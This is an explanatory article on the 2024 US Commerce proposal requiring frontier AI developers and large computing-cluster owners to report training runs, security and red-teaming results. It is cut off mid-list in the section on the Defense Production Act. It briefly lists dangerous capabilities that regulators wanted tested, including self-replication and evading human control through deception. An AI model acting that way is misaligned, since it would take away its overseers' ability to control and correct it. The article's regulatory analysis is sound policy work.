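# The 2024 US proposal to require reports from frontier AI developers and owners of large computing clusters

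## What the proposed rule would have required

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries, proposed a reporting rule for the largest AI projects in the country. Anyone planning a very large training run, or planning to acquire a very large computing cluster (a set of machines joined by a fast network to work on one job), would have had to notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions about training, security and safety tests. The rule would not have set a safety standard or required BIS's permission to train or release a model. It never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and in July 2026 the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the commerce regulations, still did not include the proposed § 702.7.

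### From a single survey to a standing duty

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for the national defence. Section 705 of the Act, headed *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president require information and reports from any person when needed to administer the Act. Since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which has passed it to BIS. There is a separate legal dispute over whether the power covers permanent reporting on AI.

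President Biden ordered the use of this power on AI in Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require two sets of reports. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to report on their training, safety tests and security "on an ongoing basis". The term means a large general-purpose AI model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

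On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event that the administration was preparing to use the DPA in this way, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had used the Act to "compel" developers to hand over safety test results. The fact sheet did not mention a survey. In *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), the law firm Mayer Brown inferred from the September proposal that the White House had been referring to the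 BIS survey. The companies had committed to categories of test, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet written a shared standard, according to Boak's *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024).

BIS routinely conducts surveys of this kind. It picks an industry, sends the firms in it a questionnaire, usually about employment, suppliers, finances, production and research, and then writes an assessment. Firms have no duty to report until they receive the questionnaire. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) highlights that the proposed rule would have changed this, because crossing a threshold would itself have created a duty to write to BIS. Charlie Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) adds that the earlier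 assessments were mostly one-off and limited in time. One of them, in 1994, was about artificial intelligence.

BIS wrote in its notice of the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that it needed an ongoing assessment, rather than a single survey, to keep policymakers' information current. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. The government therefore wanted to know how many American companies were developing dual-use foundation models or had the hardware to do so. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and whether hostile states or groups could use them to make weapons.

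Lawyers also expected the reports to inform future regulation. Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, expected them to inform export controls on AI models, and Mayer Brown expected them to inform further licensing controls. BIS did not give this purpose in its notice, but the expectation was reasonable because BIS writes export controls.

### The two thresholds

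The rule used the term "applicable activity" for whatever set off the duty to notify. There were two:

- conducting any AI model training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines are connected by data centre networking of more than 300 Gbit/s and whose theoretical maximum exceeds 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity".

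The first figure measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. The second measures speed. A note to the rule defined each multiply-accumulate step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, as two operations. Training consists mostly of these steps, so a developer who counted each as one operation would have calculated about half the true total.

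BIS defined "training" broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. It expressly included fine-tuning, the further training of a model after its main run, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. But Section 702.7 had no rule for adding the stages together. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the 10^26 threshold only if the two stages counted as one training run.

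These numbers came from EO 14110, which set interim thresholds until the department defined its own, but BIS changed the cluster test in three ways. It raised the network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which excludes clusters with slower connections. It dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, which could bring in clusters spread over several buildings. It also added the words "without sparsity", whose effect is explained below. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but BIS left those models to a separate survey.

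The two thresholds fit together arithmetically. A cluster that runs at exactly 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. That assumes the machines work at their theoretical maximum throughout, which they never do, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the maximum the same run takes about 29 days. So the cluster threshold picks out machines that could carry out a reportable training run in roughly a month.

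How many chips is that? The standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule was the H100, and the specifications that its maker NVIDIA publishes give several speeds for it, because a chip works faster when it stores numbers less precisely. The headline speeds for AI formats also assume sparsity, a technique that exploits a regular pattern of zeros in a network to skip part of the work. NVIDIA's engineers put the gain at a doubling, and a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet tells readers to halve the starred figures for work without it. The rule excluded sparsity, so the halved figures are the ones that matter:

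| Number format on the H100 SXM | Operations per second per chip, without sparsity | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 (8-bit) | 1,979 trillion | about 50,500 |
| BF16 or FP16 (16-bit) | 990 trillion | about 101,000 |
| TF32 (a reduced 32-bit format) | 495 trillion | about 202,000 |
| FP32 (ordinary 32-bit) | 67 trillion | about 1.5 million |

The proposed rule referred only to "integer or floating-point operations" and did not specify a number format, so a company with 70,000 H100s was above the threshold if measured in 8-bit operations and below it if measured in 16-bit operations. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the fastest format in which the chip can train, and NVIDIA advertises 8-bit arithmetic for training, so a cautious lawyer would have told that company to report. But the text did not require that reading. The choice between the two formats changes the number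 of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of two, and at this scale the chips cost billions of dollars.

A developer would also have had to report a qualifying training run to BIS even if the cluster it used was too small to be reportable. Twenty thousand H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic have a theoretical maximum of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the cluster threshold. At 40% of that rate, they would pass the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about 146 days.

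### One company's path through the procedure

The reporting requirement would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organised under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and non-profit laboratories were included. Winston & Strawn noted that the definition did not address the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

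Larkfield is a hypothetical Delaware company in a scenario where the rule took effect at the start of 2025. In March the company decides to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 August and finishing in late September.

The proposed rule would have required companies to email BIS a notification four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing everything they planned for the next six months. A run planned for August, for example, would have had to appear in the April notification. If BIS replied with questions, the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, it would have told the company, which would then have had 14 days to send a corrected version. BIS could have sent that version back on the same terms as often as it remained incomplete. If BIS asked for clarification of an answer, the company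 would have had seven days to respond, but could have asked for an extension of this deadline.

Larkfield's next notification is due a week later. The run has still not begun, so Larkfield lists it again. BIS promised in the notice that a company with nothing to add to such a repeat listing could simply tell BIS so.

By 15 October the model is finished and Larkfield plans nothing else above the thresholds. For seven consecutive quarters after its last notification, it must still send BIS an affirmation that it has no applicable activity, and only then can it stop reporting. The last affirmation is due on 15 April 2027, so a training run of about eight weeks results in two years of correspondence, though most of the later messages are a line long.

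That timetable follows the operative text, which required a notification to identify activities "planned in the six months following notification". In the preamble, however, BIS described quarterly reports covering both activities during the quarter and those planned for the next six months. Under the preamble's description, Larkfield's October email would have to report the completed run, and the seven affirmations would start and end a quarter later.

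The difference matters more for a company that acts quickly. A cluster at the threshold needs about a month for a reportable run, so a developer could decide on one in late April and finish it before 15 July, with nothing still planned by that date. Another paragraph of the rule required anyone who "engages in, or plans" an applicable activity to notify BIS, so the developer would have had to send a notification, but the paragraph on its contents covered only future activity. Lawyers advising clients that autumn disagreed about this. Egan and colleagues told clients that the duty covered both past and future activity, as did Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024), while Winston & Strawn described notifications of planned activity only.

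This gap looks like a drafting slip, and a final rule could have fixed it in a few words. Developers rarely plan and complete a run of this size within one quarter. The gap is more likely to matter for clusters, since a company might acquire one through a merger that it agrees and closes between two notification dates. The rule also left a related gap for existing clusters. EO 14110 covered anyone who possessed one, whereas the rule covered "coming into possession", which a long-standing owner had already done.

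### What BIS could ask

The notification itself was short. The substance lay in BIS's questions, which had to address four topics:

- current or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process;
- who owns and who holds the model weights (the numbers a trained model consists of, with which anyone can run it), and how the company protects them;
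- the results of red-teaming, meaning tests that deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, together with whatever the company did in response;
- other information on the safety and reliability of these models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security.

The notice said the government was interested in red-teaming of a model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, replicate itself, and help non-state actors obtain biological weapons. The rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model also gave examples of dangerous tasks, including evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards for users would not have exempted a model from the definition, because BIS judged models by what they could do without those safeguards.

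BIS attributed all four topics to EO 14110, but the order contains only the first three. BIS added the fourth, which was by far the loosest. The rule would also have let BIS ask about other topics, since it provided that the questions "may not be limited to" those listed. Bullock read those words as giving BIS "extremely broad and flexible" powers to gather information. The survey regulations that the rule would have joined set some limits. Under them, BIS may send a survey only after establishing its scope and purpose, and may not ask for data that an authoritative source already supplies. These limits would have kept BIS from asking about, say, a developer's advertising revenue for no stated reason, but would have done little to narrow questions about AI safety.

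The notification trigger was also broader than the questions BIS would then have asked. A training run for any AI model could trigger notification, but every topic except the last part of the fourth concerned dual-use foundation models. A company that used 10^26 operations to train a weather model or driving software would have had to notify BIS, and would then have received questions about a kind of model it did not have. BIS seems to have intended the trigger to cover only dual-use foundation models, since its preamble described the requirements as applying to those models. Arnold & Porter also summarised the trigger that way.

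The wider trigger has some merit, because a developer can estimate a run's compute six months ahead but can't know for certain what the finished model will be able to do. A duty that depended on dangerous abilities would also have let developers decide for themselves that they had none to report. The drawback is that the wider trigger would have produced some unnecessary letters. The four topics suited clusters less well. A cloud provider that rents out machines and trains nothing would have had to notify BIS of a new cluster, but none of the topics mentioned a cluster's location or total computing power, the two facts that EO 14110 had told the department to collect. BIS would have had to request them under the rule's open-ended wording.

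### Confidentiality, penalties and burden

The answers would include some of the industry's most valuable secrets. BIS acknowledged in the notice that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store it. BIS's existing survey regulations already treat every response as confidential. Nobody may publish or disclose a response unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks that rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

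The U.S. Code sets the same maximum for a person who wilfully fails to do what section 705, or a regulation under it, requires. BIS can also take civil action by issuing a subpoena for the missing answers and, if the company still refuses, asking a federal court to order it to comply. A company that disobeys the court's order is in contempt.

Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule had "significant bite", because it added no penalty of its own. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations, but a large developer with government contracts would want to avoid contempt proceedings or prison for a responsible executive. The rule was weakest against a developer that never sent the first email notifying BIS. BIS's existing enforcement section applies to a person who *receives* a survey or request for information and does not answer it, and such a developer would have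 received nothing. Prosecutors could still have relied on the statute, which covers any wilful breach of a regulation, but they would have had to learn of the training run from someone else and then prove that the silence was deliberate. The draft also borrowed a definition of "knowledge" from export control law that includes awareness of a high probability, but the word appeared nowhere else in § 702.7, so its purpose is unclear.

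BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at publication, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and noted that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It thought the number of companies would grow as the technology advanced, but it planned to revise the thresholds over time, which might limit that growth. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 a quarter, which is about two weeks' work for one person. That time would cover the notification, the security and red-teaming answers, and any corrections and clarifications. With five companies, it would be 250 hours a quarter each. Commenters disputed both the estimate and the thresholds.

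## What developers, trade groups and safety organisations wanted changed

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule. Most of the argument between industry and safety groups was about the rule's design. According to Bullock, the leading developers that commented did not object to a standing duty to report. Trade associations for large technology companies asked for a lighter rule but did not ask BIS to withdraw it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, did object on legal grounds. Non-profit groups that work on AI risk supported the rule and mostly wanted it to go further.

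### How often companies should report

The trade associations objected mainly to the quarterly reporting schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted one report a year. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), suggested one or two. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA made the same request and asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted two reports a year and more time to answer.

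BIS estimated that its proposal would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each for 15 companies. All three associations told BIS that 333 hours was too low, but none gave its own figure. Because BIS expected at most 15 companies, 333 hours is the lowest average that its estimate allows, though the Chamber called it the maximum that BIS expected of each company.

The Chamber said the time would go into coordinating the people who run a company's computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice. BIS's estimate works out to about 17 hours a quarter for each of those five groups. That looks low for a first report on a company's security and all its red-teaming, but more plausible for later quarters with little new to report.

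The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported quarterly reports in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and called their cost minimal compared with that of developing large models or running clusters. This is probably right even if BIS underestimated the hours required, as the trade associations argued. If the true figure were ten times BIS's estimate, a company would spend 3,330 hours a year on the reports, less than two full-time employees' work. The associations' better argument is that much of this time would come from a small number of technical specialists.

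The associations did not address how a change in frequency would affect the six-month planning window. Under quarterly notices, a company would list a run twice if it was planned well ahead. Under semi-annual notices, each plan would appear once, and a run decided on just after one notice could be over before the next. An annual notice with a six-month window would give BIS no advance warning of anything planned for the other half of the year. The Chamber's schedule would have needed a twelve-month window to avoid this, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) noted that developers already struggle to know all their activities six months ahead.

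MIRI thought quarterly notices were generally appropriate, but it wanted a company that unexpectedly decided on a reportable training run to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. It warned that developers would otherwise have an incentive to start risky runs just after a report. Its proposal would also have covered runs that a company planned and finished between two notification dates, which the draft rule missed.

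Other groups wanted developers to report newly discovered capabilities promptly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unforeseen dual-use capabilities (Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*). Palisade Research, another safety non-profit, proposed five days for major improvements with imminent implications for national defence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted BIS to be able to request reports between quarterly reports (*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*).

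Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposes letting BIS ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large training run, and in the two weeks before a release. The youth organisation cited a press report that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model before release. Under a quarterly schedule, BIS might have learned of this as much as two and a half months later.

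MIRI's trigger would have been the easiest to enforce, because a decision to start a run above 10^26 operations has a date and usually leaves a record. "Unforeseen" is harder to apply. FLI defined it by what one could reasonably expect from the company's planned activities, so a company that described its plans broadly would have had less to report as unforeseen.

Several commenters asked what the draft meant. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, since a start-up may have a design for a model but no money to train it. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster after first reporting it. A company apparently would not have to, because the draft did not cover continuing to run a cluster. CCIA proposed a short confirmation that the model or cluster was still in operation, which is slightly more than the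 draft required.

### What BIS should ask

Bullock reports that OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. That wording comes from EO 14110. This limit could have made it harder for BIS to use companies' answers to write export controls, which lawyers expected it to do. SIIA wanted BIS to request only records "narrowly tailored" to national defence, and warned that too much data could make the collection less useful to BIS.

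SIIA's comments also give some idea of what BIS asked in its January 2024 survey. SIIA mentioned a set of benchmarks (standard tests of a model's general performance) and questions about model evaluations, which it discussed in connection with tests for dangerous capabilities. Its other remarks imply that BIS asked about "pauses" in development or deployment and about outside evaluators' role in deciding whether a company should release a model.

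SIIA thought that some of these questions did not fit companies' practice well. It said that it often mattered more whether a developer had put the right safeguards in place, and that a focus on pausing could miss this. It added that outside evaluators gave valuable advice on risk but were not typically in a position to declare a model suitable for release, and that many safeguards belonged partly in the application built around a model. SIIA wanted room for open-ended answers so that companies could explain these points. This is in tension with OpenAI's request for standardised information, because BIS would find open-ended answers harder to compare across companies.

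METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) contains some of the most specific proposals for making companies' answers comparable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, noted that BIS had named four such capabilities in its notice, including self-replication, but had left them out of the rule's text. METR wanted BIS to add them and to tie the tests to draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-1. It also pointed out a drafting error: the rule asked what a company had done to "improve performance" on red-team tests, but a better score on a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon means a more dangerous model.

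METR listed measures that BIS could request, including WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge; Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges; and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It also suggested asking how much a company's employees expected AI progress to speed up in the next year. SIIA was wary of benchmarks, which it called imperfect proxies at some risk of being gamed. METR expected newer tests to supplement or replace its suggestions. Both groups wanted BIS to revise its questions as testing improved, and the draft allowed this.

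FLI wanted companies to hand over raw data and anomalous results as well as scores, because an average can hide the result that matters. Chaudhry gave a hypothetical case in which 100 biologists test a model and find that it makes them 10% better on average at procuring and developing a biological weapon. Ten of them might have found a 20% gain and another ten no gain. FLI also wanted anonymised profiles of the testers, showing their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. Where a company could not share the raw data, FLI would have accepted the range and distribution of the results. For biological tests, that fallback looks like the better request, because it would have shown BIS the ten worrying results without creating another copy of any dangerous instructions the model had produced.

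For computing clusters, MIRI proposed a fifth topic covering their location, capabilities, usage and security. This would have filled the gap that the draft's four topics left on clusters. MIRI also wanted to know:

- how many chips of each type a cluster contained, and how much power it used;
- how much of its work was training and how much was running finished models;
- who its large customers were, including customers below the reporting threshold, who might be trying to avoid the rule;
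- how its operator would shut it down in an emergency.

On the last point, MIRI cited a fire at a French data centre where turning off the electricity took three hours because the building had no universal cut-off.

FLI went further and proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chipmakers would report large purchases and data centres would report their chips, so BIS could check developers' reports against both. Within a year, chip sellers would have had to confirm where chips were by methods such as timing a chip's reply to a cryptographic challenge. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than about 150 km away. Chaudhry also suggested that a cluster threshold of 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate than 10^20, since a cluster of that speed could complete a run of 10^26 operations in roughly a quarter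 (116 days at its theoretical maximum speed). About 5,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would reach the lower threshold. The proposed rule would have covered at most 15 companies, and these changes would have brought it closer to supervision of the market for AI chips.

FLI, Palisade and IAPS all wanted BIS to hear directly from companies' employees. Palisade proposed that employees write to the same mailbox that companies would use for their notifications. Employees would have at least anonymity and, if possible, protection against retaliation, and companies would confirm that their non-disclosure agreements did not prevent such reports. Palisade also wanted BIS to interview employees from several teams every quarter. IAPS wanted third parties to be able to report to BIS too.

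This was probably the most useful addition anyone proposed. The draft gave BIS no independent way to learn of a training run that a developer had failed to report or a test result it had left out. Employees could have told BIS about both. A mailbox would have required almost nothing from companies, though the interviews would have taken more of their time.

Mozilla also wanted questions on training data and on red-teaming for bias. The draft's definition of red-teaming mentioned discriminatory outputs, but BIS would have found a question about bias harder to connect to the national defence than one about biological weapons.

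### How to protect the answers

Trade associations and safety groups agreed that ordinary email was not secure enough. SIIA described the common practice of sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another, which fails if an attacker gets into the inbox that holds both. METR wanted end-to-end encryption, with BIS publishing a key that anyone could use to encrypt a message but only authorised BIS staff able to decrypt it. CAIP suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA pointed to the portal that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, uses to collect statements on secure software development. It also wanted BIS to keep the reported information in an isolated environment.

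The draft required email for notifications but let BIS choose how companies would send their answers, so BIS could have set up a secure portal for the most sensitive material without changing the text. But notifications would also have been worth stealing, because they would have listed a developer's largest planned training runs up to six months ahead.

The three trade associations also raised the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the reports exempted, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. Companies probably had this protection already, because FOIA allows agencies to withhold confidential commercial information and, under certain conditions, records that another statute makes confidential. BIS had stated in the Federal Register that section 705(d) of the DPA would protect everything submitted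 under the rule. Even so, BIS could easily have reassured companies by stating explicitly that the reports were exempt.

Safety groups worried that too much secrecy would make the reports less useful. MIRI proposed tiers of confidentiality that would give the strictest protection to algorithmic secrets, the locations of model weights and cybersecurity details, but let BIS share the results of dangerous-capability tests with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body. IAPS wanted clear criteria for passing safety-critical information to other organisations, and Mozilla wanted BIS to share cyber threats and vulnerabilities with open-source developers. Strict confidentiality rules were already in force, so BIS would have needed to work out what it could share and with whom, and METR asked it to publish guidelines on this.

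### Whether compute is the right trigger

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that compute is a poor measure of risk. A model trained with a great deal of compute may pose little threat, while one trained with less may perform better and be more dangerous. The Center wanted BIS to base thresholds on performance and update them as capabilities and risks changed. It pointed out that the draft NIST guidance already assessed risk by capabilities, though it conceded that the link between a model's capability and its potential for harm can be unclear.

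CAIP supported compute as an interim and evolving threshold, Encode Justice called it "likely the best proxy" available, and MIRI wanted to keep it until someone found a better measure. MIRI acknowledged that compute has defects as a measure. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute. Fine-tuning, tools or better prompts can greatly improve a model in one area for little extra compute. A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers a question, as OpenAI had just demonstrated with its o1 model.

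The draft would not have covered that last kind of improvement, because it counted only operations from which a model learns. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason would have counted towards the 10^26 threshold, but the operations the model later uses to reason about a user's problem would not.

MIRI's estimate of algorithmic progress shows how quickly a fixed threshold could become outdated. It put the time in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves at about eight months. At that rate, two years bring three halvings, and 10^26 operations become

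10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25.

If the trend continued, a developer in October 2026 could match a model trained at the 2024 threshold with an eighth of the compute, and would not have had to report the training run. This supports the Center's claim that capable models can fall below compute thresholds.

BIS wanted notice before training, when there is no finished model to test, so a performance threshold might not have been able to replace the compute threshold. A rule could use both, with compute triggering advance notice and dangerous test results triggering reports on finished models of any size. The drawback is that smaller developers would have to run the tests to find out whether the rule applied to them.

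Mozilla, MIRI and Encode Justice all wanted BIS to review the thresholds regularly, and Mozilla and Encode Justice suggested every six months. Mozilla wanted the rule to stay focused on frontier models as the industry grew, which implies raising the threshold. MIRI, however, expected that BIS might have to lower it because smaller models would become dangerous. The right direction depends on whether the rule was meant to follow the few most advanced projects or to find every model above a certain level of danger, and BIS gave reasons for both aims in its notice.

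Commenters disagreed less about how to measure training compute. SIIA and CCIA wanted BIS to follow principles published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members had agreed on them after the January survey. A common method could have settled whether a developer must add the compute used in fine-tuning to that of its main training run.

Encode Justice found a similar problem in the lower threshold that EO 14110 set for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. If "primarily" means more than half, a model whose training data is 60% biological falls within the category. A model with twice as much training data, 40% of it biological, falls outside it, even though it was trained on a third more biological data.

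### Open-source projects

Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation also worried about projects with no clear owner. Mozilla gave the example of an American who contributes to a large open-source AI project in their free time, and the project later passes the threshold. The volunteer has no control over the project and may not know who started it, where that person is or what work is planned next. Mozilla asked what BIS would require of such a person. The Center feared that centralised reporting would discourage people from contributing.

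Volunteer contributors probably faced little risk of having to report. The duty fell on whoever was "conducting" a training run, and writing part of the code is not conducting the run on any natural reading. A run of 10^26 operations also needs thousands of advanced chips for months, which some identifiable organisation would almost certainly have to provide. But the draft covered individuals as well as companies, and it defined "company" to include any group of people "organized in some manner", so an explicit exclusion for contributors would have been worth adding. An exclusion would also have been worth adding for people who download a published model and fine-tune it. Their own runs would be far below the threshold, but the draft did not expressly rule out adding the original developer's compute to theirs.

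BIS planned to ask who possessed a model's weights and how the company protected them. These questions were a more serious problem for open models, because once a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone may have a copy and the weights are no longer secret. Mozilla argued that openness can improve security in other ways, because outsiders can find and report flaws, and asked BIS to explain how its thinking on cybersecurity applied to open projects.

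## Whether the Defense Production Act authorises standing AI reports

BIS can require companies to report only where Congress has authorised it to. For the proposed rule it relied on section 705 of the DPA, and the legal dispute was over the meaning of a few broad phrases in that section and in the Act's definition of "national defense". No court ruled on the question, because the rule never took effect. The Act probably did authorise standing reports on AI, though BIS would have found its most open-ended questions harder to defend than the reporting requirement itself.

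### What the Act says

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person", whether "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make people keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. He may use these powers only where "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. The section also expressly covers industry studies.

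The Act defines "national defense" broadly. The definition that BIS quoted in the Federal Register covers military and energy production, aid to foreign countries for their armed forces or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". Bullock notes that the definition also covers protecting and restoring critical infrastructure at home. BIS did not quote that part, and the Center for AI Policy suggested adding critical infrastructure to the rule's background section. The addition would have helped BIS, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is an obvious threat to power grids and hospitals.

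BIS held its general power to survey industry long before EO 14110, through a delegation in Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012. Revoking EO 14110 did not remove that power. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon were preparing to survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), according to Newsroom America.

### BIS's argument

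BIS had to connect general-purpose AI models, which companies sell mostly to civilians, with the defence industry. It started from competition. Industries and governments around the world were working to build dual-use foundation models into their defence capabilities, so American defence manufacturers would have to do the same to keep up. Under the Act, the international competitiveness of American industry bears directly on its ability to support the national defence. BIS then argued that the government needed to know four things:

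1. Who can build the models. The government might have to stimulate development, or support particular types of model, to make sure that the defence industry could get them.
2. Whether the models are reliable. Knowing how developers trained and tested their models would help the government judge how far the defence industry could use them.
3. Whether the models are secure. Knowing how developers protected their models would help the government decide which ones could go into defence products.
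4. What adversaries could do with the models. Test results on, say, biological weapons would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures, or whether developers needed better safeguards against theft and misuse.

Asking who can build the models is an ordinary industrial-base question. Title III of the Act lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of goods needed for national defence, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The president can't sensibly decide whether to subsidise a technology without knowing who makes it. Questions about reliability and security fit this category almost as well, because a government that plans to use AI in missiles needs to know whether it works.

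The argument about adversaries has the weakest connection to the Act. Investing in countermeasures is still industrial policy, but the Act's main powers are to prioritise government orders and to finance production, and neither lets the government make an AI developer adopt safeguards. If BIS had asked a question only to find out whether developers needed such safeguards, it would have had trouble explaining how the answer helped it administer the Act.

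### The case against

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued in its comment that the DPA is an "emergency" statute and that, outside emergencies, the government should not use it for purposes not directly related to defence production. According to Bullock, several prominent Republican officials had complained more broadly, in the months after President Biden signed EO 14110, that the Act did not authorise the reports.

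Critics could make a good textual case against BIS's authority to require standing reports. Section 705 serves the rest of the Act, which is about getting industry to produce things. The kind of inquiry Congress expressly mentioned is a study, which normally has a subject and an end. BIS's earlier surveys mostly fitted that description. But the proposed rule had no end date and left BIS's questions open-ended, and BIS wanted the answers for policy decisions in general.

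Another objection is that BIS's reading has no clear limit. Almost every large industry contributes something to energy, infrastructure or homeland security. If that were enough, BIS could demand quarterly reports from carmakers, hospitals or banks on any risk it found concerning. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole statute, calling it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

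Concern about section 705 long predates AI regulation. When President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Act in October 1992, he objected that using the section to collect industrial-base data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. His order was narrower than this objection, so it is not a direct precedent against the BIS rule. He restricted the use of subpoenas, search warrants and other intrusive techniques in carrying out section 722 of the Act, and added that agencies could still use section 705 for other programmes (Bush 1992, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library).

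Bush declined to use the power but did not deny having it. Congress also amended section 705 in 2003 to expressly mention industry studies, so his remark is weak evidence about what the section now allows. It is better evidence that a president can accept that he has the power and still think it unwise to compel this kind of reporting in peacetime.

### The replies

Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, thought that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was unlawful. He argued that nothing in the Act prevents a survey under section 705 from being continuous. The section's wording also gives his argument some support, because it lets the president require people to keep records, which is a continuing duty, and puts no time limit on reports.

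Bullock drew on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), Baker argued that existing laws gave the government tools to govern AI. He expected "challenge and controversy" if the government used section 705 to question private AI companies, but he thought the section "clearly written" and its authority "strong". He wrote this more than two years before EO 14110.

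The DPA's history suggests that it is not only for emergencies. When Congress first renewed the Act in 1953, it let the president's powers to requisition property and control prices and wages expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It kept Title VII, which contains section 705, and has renewed the Act dozens of times since. A 2026 House bill, H.R. 7688, would let the president prioritize government orders under Title I only after an emergency or disaster is officially declared, which suggests that the Act does not already contain that condition.

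Congress has also broadened the definition of national defence over the years, and with it the purposes for which presidents may use the Act, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) told lawmakers. Presidents of both parties have taken advantage of this:

- the government used the Act to supply natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001;
- the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used it against COVID-19;
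- President Biden used it to invest in clean energy;
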